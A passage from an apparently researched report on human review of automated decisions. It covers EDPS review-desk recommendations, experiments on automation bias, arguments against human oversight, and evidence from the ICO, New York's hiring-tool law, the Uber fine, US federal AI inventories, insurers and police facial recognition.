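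The ICO advises organisations to track the results of challenges, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. But people with a good case are more likely to complain, so if 40 of 100 challenged refusals turn out to be wrong, the error rate among all refusals is probably well below 40%. The figure also excludes errors that affected people who never complained, so a lender needs to check its own sample of unchallenged refusals too.

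### A review desk based on the EDPS checklist

The EDPS checklist of May 2026 lists practical ways to meet these general requirements. Most could also work for a private lender such as the one in the earlier examples, whose software sends 2,200 applications a month to loan officers for 15 minutes of review each.

**What the officer sees.** Besides the confidence score and plain-language summary, the EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data the officer does not need and making the override button easy to reach. The EDPS background paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that in non-urgent tasks, reviewers may be asked for their own decision before they see the system's. An officer would read the file, record "approve" or "refuse", and only then see that the model gave default a score of 0.62. This takes a little longer, but it shows the lender how often officers change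 their minds to agree with the model.

The EDPS suggests a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after especially grave or distressing decisions. At 15 minutes a file, an officer with seven hours for reviews can handle 28 files a day. Four officers working 20 days a month can handle 2,240, only 40 more than the lender needs, so a backlog would form if one officer were ill for a week. The lender should decide beforehand whether it will hire temporary staff or make applicants wait, because otherwise the officers will probably read the files faster.

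**A second officer.** For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, the EDPS wants more than one person to review the case independently. If each officer is wrong 4% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.16% of cases, and they will disagree in 7.7%, or about 169 of the 2,200 applications, which somebody has to settle. The share in which both are wrong is probably higher, because both officers read the same file and may see the same misleading score. Reviewing every application twice would also take another 550 hours a month, so the lender might use a second officer only for refusals.

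The EDPS also recommends a procedure for resolving disagreements between a person and a system that reports high confidence. This could backfire if an officer can agree with the model in one click but must escalate the case to disagree, because the extra work gives her a reason to agree. The lender could avoid this by also escalating a random share of agreements.

Reviewers who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them. The EDPS therefore recommends inserting false cases, without affecting any real person, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. Airports already do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide to Article 14, lists "forced error", apparently the same idea, among its measures for keeping overseers aware. If the lender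 plants wrong recommendations in 50 files and its officers catch 40, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%.

The EDPS recommends periodically testing how well staff decide on their own, and rotating them between tasks. Budzyń et al. (2025) studied four Polish centres whose doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but a deployer that never tests its staff without the system would not notice such a decline.

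Operators should be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a widespread fault, without fear of reprisal. After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause instead of someone to blame. It should also revisit its review procedures whenever the system changes, because reviewers who have learned one version's weaknesses may look for the wrong mistakes in the next.

**Override rates and log audits.** The EDPS recommends measuring how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. It also recommends auditing a sample of decision logs, for instance 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For this lender, 10% of the deferred cases would be 220 files a month.

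An override rate means little on its own. The EDPS paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed because the tool was right or because they never questioned it. Two loan officers with identical override rates can also have opposite effects. Suppose each reviews 1,000 files, and the model's recommendation is wrong in 100 of them:

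| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Model's mistakes corrected | 80 | 30 |
| Model's right answers overturned | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 140 |

Officer A removes more than half of the model's mistakes, and Officer B increases the total by 40. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. If one kind of error costs more than the other, the lender should weight them accordingly. Until the loans are repaid or default, the lender has to use planted files and independent second reviews in place of the correct answers.

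### What experiments have found about reviewers

Much of the experimental evidence dates from before 2025 and involves weaker models than those sold today. It still matters because it concerns the people using the models as much as the models themselves.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues of 27 radiologists, mentioned earlier. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

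| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the suggestions had no influence, the two columns would be about the same. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The experiment didn't use a real AI system, and a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust in ordinary work. The figures therefore show how strongly a suggestion can influence a reviewer, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

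In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written cases with advice from a real language model. The researchers put deliberate errors into some of the advice given to half of the doctors. That group's diagnostic score averaged about 73%, against 85% for the others, even though all of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Training alone is evidently not enough to keep doctors from being misled by wrong advice, although the trial was small and did not test how untrained doctors would have done.

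People can also trust a system too little. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes a 2015 experiment in which participants predicted how successful songs would be. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, they tended to prefer human forecasts, even though those had up to twice as many errors.

Both problems appeared in a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In early 2023, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance. The applicants also received a small loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to repay.

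The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used facts that included gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. That summer, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third decided alone, a third had a fair model's advice and a third had a generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

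The warning had little apparent effect. The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. On their own, they had favoured women. The fair models removed this preference, while the generic models, which favoured men, led them to discriminate against women. The generic models also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair models did not reduce bias by nationality, because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

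The professionals also did not follow the advice closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. On average, those with a model earned no more than those without, even though the advice passed its bias on to their choices.

The stakes were a few euros, and adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job. The researchers also trained the models on the same applicants the professionals chose from, with no separate test set, which may exaggerate the benefit of following the models. But the reviewers were real professionals, and follow-up interviews help explain their decisions. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put their employer first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and feedback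 on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the project that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Showing reviewers how sure the model is

The experimental evidence that confidence scores help reviewers is modest. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should have, but their final answers were no more accurate. A low confidence score helps only if the reviewer has a better source of information than the model. An officer who sees a score of 0.55 and has only the facts the model had can do little more than guess.

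Prediction sets, the lists of possible answers that conformal prediction produces, have done somewhat better. In a 2024 experiment, Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with sets that grew or shrank with the model's uncertainty than with sets of a fixed size. The same year, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had 2,751 participants label images, and those who had to choose an answer from the set did better than those who could also choose one outside it.

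Restricting the reviewer to the system's list made the labels more accurate, but a reviewer who cannot depart from that list lacks the authority that the ICO and the AI Act require. If the only possible answers were "approve" and "refuse", the reviewer would also have no choice whenever the list contained a single answer. Labelling pictures is also very different from judging people, and a loan officer may know facts that no model was given.

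Explanations have mixed effects too. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose significantly worse treatments when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A plausible reason can make a bad answer more persuasive. But a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes the answer easier to check. In a loan decision, "income 3,200, from the payslip on page 2" is easy to check, unlike "low overall stability", because the officer can turn to page 2.

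A deployer should therefore test its review screen on its own staff before relying on it. It can show half the officers the file with the score and the other half only the file, then compare how many planted errors each group catches. Showing badly calibrated scores could do harm, since an officer who sees 0.95 beside a wrong answer has a reason not to look further.

### When the model is right more often than the reviewer

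In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference overall.

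Models have since overtaken people at many more tasks. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its diagnostic system was right in 80% of fairly typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for generalist physicians. On very hard published cases, the figures were 83% and 36%. The system and the physicians both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases.

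Suppose one of these physicians reviewed the system's answers to the emergency cases, and that her mistakes were unrelated to the system's. She would be wrong and the system right in 42% of cases (0.80 × 0.53), and the reverse would be true in 9% (0.20 × 0.47). If she always replaced the system's answer with her own, accuracy would fall from 80% to 47%. If she overrode it only in that 9%, accuracy would rise to 89%. The value of her review therefore depends on whether she can tell these two kinds of disagreement apart, which her diagnostic accuracy does not measure.

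Microsoft's study compared the system with physicians, so it does not measure how well physicians would review the system's output. Because the cases were simulated, nobody had to notice that a patient looked frightened or had misunderstood a question. Specialists might also have done better than generalists on cases in their own field. But assuming that these limits account for a gap of 33 points would be unwise.

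A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still be useful if she has information the model lacks. The loan officer who noticed a new permanent contract had such information, though she was no better than the model at predicting defaults. A reviewer can also discover that a payslip belongs to another applicant, or that a case is unlike any in the model's training data. And when an applicant objects, somebody has to listen and answer for the decision, which is valuable even if the decision doesn't change.

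Review is most likely to lower accuracy when the officer has only the information the model has, gets no feedback on her past decisions, and overrides on a general impression. It would be safer to let officers override for any reason, as long as they write it down, than to permit overrides only for listed reasons such as new evidence or a factual error. Under the ICO's draft criteria, a reviewer needs discretion, and one who may depart from the model only on approved grounds might not have enough. The lender can later compare the written reasons with what happened and show officers which of their instincts were right.

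The law may also require a review that makes decisions less accurate. Under the earlier deferral rule, reviewing applications scored above 0.96 increased the number of errors if officers were wrong 4% of the time. A lender in Munich might still need a person to consider every refusal to keep its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It then has good reason to pay for better information for its officers, because a review that only repeats the model's work takes time and adds mistakes.

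### The case against human oversight

Technology policy researcher Ben Green made the best-known argument against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make things worse, by giving agencies an excuse to adopt faulty or controversial systems, since a person will supposedly catch the mistakes, and by shifting the blame to that person when she does not.

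The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". The employee nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A loan officer who approves 100 recommendations a day has her name on every one, though she had no part in choosing the model, the threshold or how many files she reviews.

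Green proposed replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. Before an agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any planned human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation, where the experiments suggest it belongs. The process would be slow, though, and is easier to imagine for a welfare agency than for a private lender that changes its model several times a year.

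Some financial regulators also doubt the value of human review. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important. That makes sense for a bank's fraud filter, which has to accept or block a card payment before anyone could review it. Making a senior manager answerable for the filter's error rates would probably protect customers better than a nominal reviewer would. But that accountability does little for a customer whose account was wrongly frozen, because she still needs someone who can look at her case and unfreeze it.

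Defenders of human review can reply that most of the failures involved reviewers who never had a fair chance to do the job well. The EDPS paper takes four necessary conditions for effective review from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to use her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role.

Poland's employment service shows how a review process can fail in several ways at once. From 2014 to 2019, according to the EDPS, it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In the robodebt affair, the EDPS adds, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices,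 but targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

This reply is only partly convincing. It explains past failures, but no one has shown that an organisation can meet all four conditions at a reasonable cost for thousands of cases a month. Most radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed bad suggestions even though they had relevant expertise, no manager discouraging them and no evident reason to want a wrong answer. The conditions are better understood as minimum requirements that don't guarantee effective review.

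One argument for human review does not depend on accuracy. *Better together* (2025), an article on fairness in the AI Act, describes human involvement as a political choice that societies might keep even if machines could do the overseeing. Someone facing eviction, for example, may reasonably want a person to take responsibility for the decision. This argument supports human review only if the reviewer can actually change the decision.

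The EDPS agrees with part of Green's criticism. It warns in the checklist that human oversight is no substitute for sound design. It says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

It makes more sense to apply the warning to frequent corrections than to frequent deferrals. The lender's system sends 22% of applications to officers, but deferring uncertain cases is part of the design, and the lender can plan its staffing around it. The design has failed if officers often have to reverse answers that the model gave with high confidence. Taken literally, the warning could cover any system that defers many cases, which would perversely favour a system that classifies uncertain cases anyway over one that refers them to a person.

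A low override rate can mean that the model is good or that nobody is reading the files. A lender can find out which by planting errors and counting how many the officers catch. If officers override 2% of recommendations and catch nine planted errors in ten, the model is probably good. If they catch only one in ten at that override rate, the lender has no working review. If officers overturn 30% of the refusals that the model scored above 0.95, and later repayments show they were right, the lender should withdraw the model instead of hiring more officers.

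## How far organisations follow the guidance

An organisation can fall short of the guidance on human review in three ways. It may let software decide cases without human review. It may employ reviewers who approve whatever the software proposes. Or its staff may see that a result is uncertain and treat it as certain anyway. A company with no reviewers has to appoint some, but adding more won't help if the existing ones never disagree with the software.

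Most of the evidence covers organisations that volunteered, drew complaints or reported on themselves, so it is better evidence of how these failures happen than of how common they are.

### Employers that automate without realising it

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, how they use software to recruit. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

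Most of the employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager saw the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In some cases a manager just clicked to confirm the rejection of these candidates, and in others nobody intervened. The ICO treats the decisions in both cases as solely automated.

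The volume of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* describes one company that gets about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 830 hours, or five months of work. A company that bought a scoring tool to avoid that work has little reason to have staff read every application.

UK law allows automatic rejection of job applicants if the employer provides safeguards. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the regulator, the ICO, warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may mean rejection before a recruiter sees their application. But employers that don't think they are automating decisions see no need for the safeguards. Most of the privacy notices the ICO read were too vague to tell candidates what the software did with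 their data, and some only referred them to another company's policy. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, though a few regularly checked the outcomes for bias.

Some of the findings were positive. Many employers already had a procedure for contesting recruitment decisions, which they could extend to automated ones. The ICO saw nobody using AI to detect emotions in video interviews. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the time the report appeared.

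The ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. It named no employers or tools, did not study what happened to applicants, and wrote "many" and "most" instead of giving numbers. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than those who don't, so practice elsewhere may well be worse, but the report can't support a national estimate.

The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Some respondents may have been thinking of simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, which the ICO does not count as decisions.

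### What British organisations say about themselves

Official surveys are much more reassuring. The regulator's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (ICO, 2026), collects several of them. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, though 10% of large businesses did. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its output, 67% said they checked it significantly, and 2% reported no oversight.

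In the assessment, the ICO reasons that true ADM is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Its recruitment report from the same month gives good reason to doubt this, because it found that employers who called their tools "decision support" were often wrong. An employer who made that mistake would also have answered "no" to a survey question about ADM, so the 1% includes only businesses that know they are automating decisions.

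The 84% figure has a similar weakness. A manager who glances at a low-scoring candidate before rejecting him could honestly say she checks the output. The survey also covered AI of every kind, so many respondents may have been checking low-stakes output, such as the wording of a marketing email.

Even the meaning of "automated decision-making" (ADM) varies between surveys. In 2024 the Bank of England found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI and that 55% of their applications involved ADM, but the ICO reports that only 2% of these were fully autonomous. The Bank evidently counted systems in which people still played a part, many of which would fall outside the legal definition of ADM.

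The evidence on British public authorities comes from lists of systems rather than surveys. The central government's register of algorithmic tools had more than 100 entries by November 2025. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, separately counted at least 55 automated tools across public authorities, ten of which made decisions that affected people's legal rights or were similarly significant. The government's register doesn't usually give the number of cases a tool handles, so the number of entries doesn't show how many people are affected.

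### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to hiring software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" an employer's own judgement. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises employers' main duties. They must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

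The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor ratio complies as long as it publishes the figure.

According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers published only 19 audits in the first six months. In another 2024 study, by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

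Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so these low numbers are not proof that hundreds of them broke it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the score is just one factor among several.

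In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcing the rules on hiring tools. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called the department's enforcement ineffective. The department relied largely on complaints to find breaches, but when auditors rang the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one breach, while state auditors found at least 17 potential breaches in the same material. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

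The state auditors examined the enforcer and the documents employers had published, not how the employers hire. The 17 problems they found are only potential breaches. But the city had found one problem in the same files, which is strong evidence that its low count reflected weak checking.

Better enforcement would not settle what an audit must cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An employer could therefore have a bias audit that finds no problems even if its recruiters reject every low scorer without reading the application.

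### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest case about decisions with no human reviewer is Uber's. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the company €824,990,000. The case began with 171 French drivers who complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

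Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and suspended drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud. Examples in a Reuters report carried by CNA include drivers who seemed to take needless detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips they did not mean to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, or to permanent removal if they persisted. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, the AP. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

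Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation of any kind. It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to Nairametrics, Uber says it ended the automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022. A spokesperson told Just Auto that drivers now get human review and can appeal. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

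Parts of Uber's reply are compatible with the AP's findings. A suspension can be brief and still be imposed without human involvement, and a driver who loses a weekend's fares may not be able to make up the income. Courts could reasonably be asked to decide how short a suspension must be before it no longer affects a driver significantly. But Uber and the AP contradict each other on permanent deactivation, and the public summaries don't include the evidence needed to settle the disagreement.

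Uber's figure of 126 drivers covers a single year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published a count, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The size of the fine does not indicate the number of drivers either. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, which is €1.78 billion based on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the AP chose a little under half of that. The final amount could be much lower, since companies have overturned or are still contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced.

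Like the AP, the Dutch contact point for complaints about multinational companies has criticised Uber's deactivations. The contact point handles complaints under voluntary international guidelines. According to the OECD, it found in May 2025 that the practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance handling.

The Uber case can't show how often platforms deactivate people automatically, because regulators mostly investigate companies that somebody has complained about. A platform where staff carefully review every suspension is unlikely to appear in a decision like this one. The evidence is also old, since the drivers complained to the French regulator in 2020 and the practices had ended about four years before the AP imposed the fine.

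An organisation can avoid a fine without following good practice. The Dutch data protection authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. People can also complain about a breach only if they know their rights, and PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents in a survey by the authority did not know about their right to human intervention.

### American agencies and the April 2026 deadline

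US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can partly check how they met the 3 April 2026 deadline for safeguards on high-impact uses.

US federal agencies began with large gaps in their reporting on safeguards. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the 2025 inventories, in which 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, according to GovExec (2026). For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, so this does not mean that 85% were unsafe, but the public had no way to know whether they were.

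When the federal AI risk management deadline passed, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies. The table gives some of the results from their article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Safeguards for all 90 deployed high-impact uses | It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, so the rules no longer applied |
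| Labor | Safeguards for its one high-impact use | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | Safeguards for its one high-impact use | In its inventory, monitoring was unfinished and the independent review incomplete |
| State | One high-impact use retired | No information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use reclassified as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
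| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact | It did not answer questions |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory | Whether they had met the deadline |

The 90 uses at Veterans Affairs are nearly all of the compliant uses these agencies reported. Even there, a completed form shows only that someone filled in every field, not how well the safeguards work. Patients would want to know that, because the department's tools help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams.

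The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report any waivers, but FedScoop found hardly any. The one it describes excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact. By contrast, 206 AI uses received year-long extensions under the Biden administration's similar rules, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*.

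The shortage of waivers could mean that agencies were ready, or that they found it easier to remove the "high-impact" label from systems, which then needed no waiver. Among the uses Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 that had counted as risky under the old rules kept the equivalent label and 32 lost it, while only eight others gained it. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

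The Department of Energy's two downgrades are easy to defend, because they were for Microsoft's Copilot products, which people mostly use as general office assistants. Other downgrades are harder to assess because the agency gave no reason. Homeland Security published its update in late July, with more than 50 high-impact uses. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department's border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without explanation and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate reader back to the "pilot" stage, where the rules are looser, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

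ICE also retired two classifiers of the kind this report covers. Hurricane Score, in use since February 2019, rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The other screened CVs and had been running only since January 2026. The rules require ICE to retire systems that lack safeguards, but it is unclear whether it retired these two for that reason, because the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

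Agencies also disagree widely about what counts as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the health department applied the label to two of its nearly 450 uses. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The health department's work may differ from the others', but it seems unlikely to differ that much. In August 2026 the government's personnel office added to the uncertainty by advising that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

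Staffing may become a bigger obstacle than paperwork. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is one official's view, but it is consistent with the earlier review-desk calculation, in which losing one officer for a week created a backlog.

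### Insurance claims that doctors refused in seconds

Formal review can be too quick to change any decisions. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches.

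Cigna replied that the software did simple matching and was not AI, and that nobody went without care because the software checked claims after treatment. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to a patient who has to pay the bill. The case does not show how often the refusals were wrong, though, and a doctor may not need long to confirm an obvious coding error.

Plaintiffs suing another insurer, UnitedHealth, allege that it used a model called nH Predict to cut short elderly patients' stays in nursing facilities. They also allege that about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the model decides coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, without ruling on whether the allegations are true.

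Broader figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run health plans for older and disabled Americans. KFF, a health research organisation, found that these insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed nearly one refusal in ten. The share of mistaken refusals could be higher, since almost nine in ten refusals were never appealed, or lower, since an appeal sometimes succeeds only because the doctor sends in a missing document. KFF's data don't separate refusals that software proposed from those that began with a person, so they can't be used to measure the effect of AI.

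### Face matches that police treated as proof

Police work provides the clearest examples of staff ignoring uncertainty. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 23 American police departments with detailed records of their use of facial recognition. Fifteen had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One officer wrote of a "100% match", which a similarity score cannot establish. The newspaper knew of at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide after such matches.

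Departments that keep good records may be more careful than the rest, so these findings probably don't exaggerate the problem. But they cover only known failures, and the Post could not work out how many searches produced a weak match that officers sensibly discarded.

According to documents that the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025, tests of the face search in Britain's national police database had found that it wrongly matched women, black people and people aged 40 or under more often than others. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a possible match in September 2024 to reduce this disparity. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month after making it.

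The forces had a point, but they were weighing their own lost leads against harm that falls mainly on the people wrongly matched. Officials say trained staff check every possible match. This only partly addresses the problem, because staff may accept wrong matches, just as radiologists readily followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment.

Mobile Fortify may be the most worrying current case. American immigration agents use the app to photograph people and compare their faces with a database. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the news site 404 Media that ICE officials regarded a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate. This is a political opponent's account of what officials said, and it doesn't show what agents do in practice.

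If the account is right, the practice is hard to reconcile with Homeland Security's rules, which forbid staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department has kept that ban but now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including its prohibitions, if the exception is lawful and consistent with government-wide policy.

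### Measuring the use of confidence scores

None of these surveys, audits and investigations measured how many deployers receive a confidence score, choose a threshold with their own data, or send uncertain cases to a person. The British figures cover how much organisations check, but not how they decide what to check. New York's auditors calculate selection rates. American agencies report on safeguards including testing, training and appeals, but they could describe all of those without mentioning a threshold.

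The closest evidence comes from the ICO's recruitment findings, but the scores on the managers' dashboards rated how well each candidate suited the job, not how certain that rating was. A score of 40 out of 100 indicates a poor fit, but the rating could be well supported or based on little more than a two-line answer. The managers trusted the suitability scores too much, but they had no measure of uncertainty to ignore, and showing them one might or might not have helped.

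Changes in what vendors sell cannot replace a survey of deployers. AWS closed its human review service to new customers, which might mean that few deployers were routing cases by confidence, or that those who did had built their own systems.

A regulator could close much of this gap by asking each deployer what threshold it uses, who chose it and on what data, what share of cases fell below it last year, and how many of those a reviewer decided differently from the software. A lender with the kind of log described earlier could answer in an afternoon. If a deployer could not answer, the regulator would still learn a good deal about its review process.
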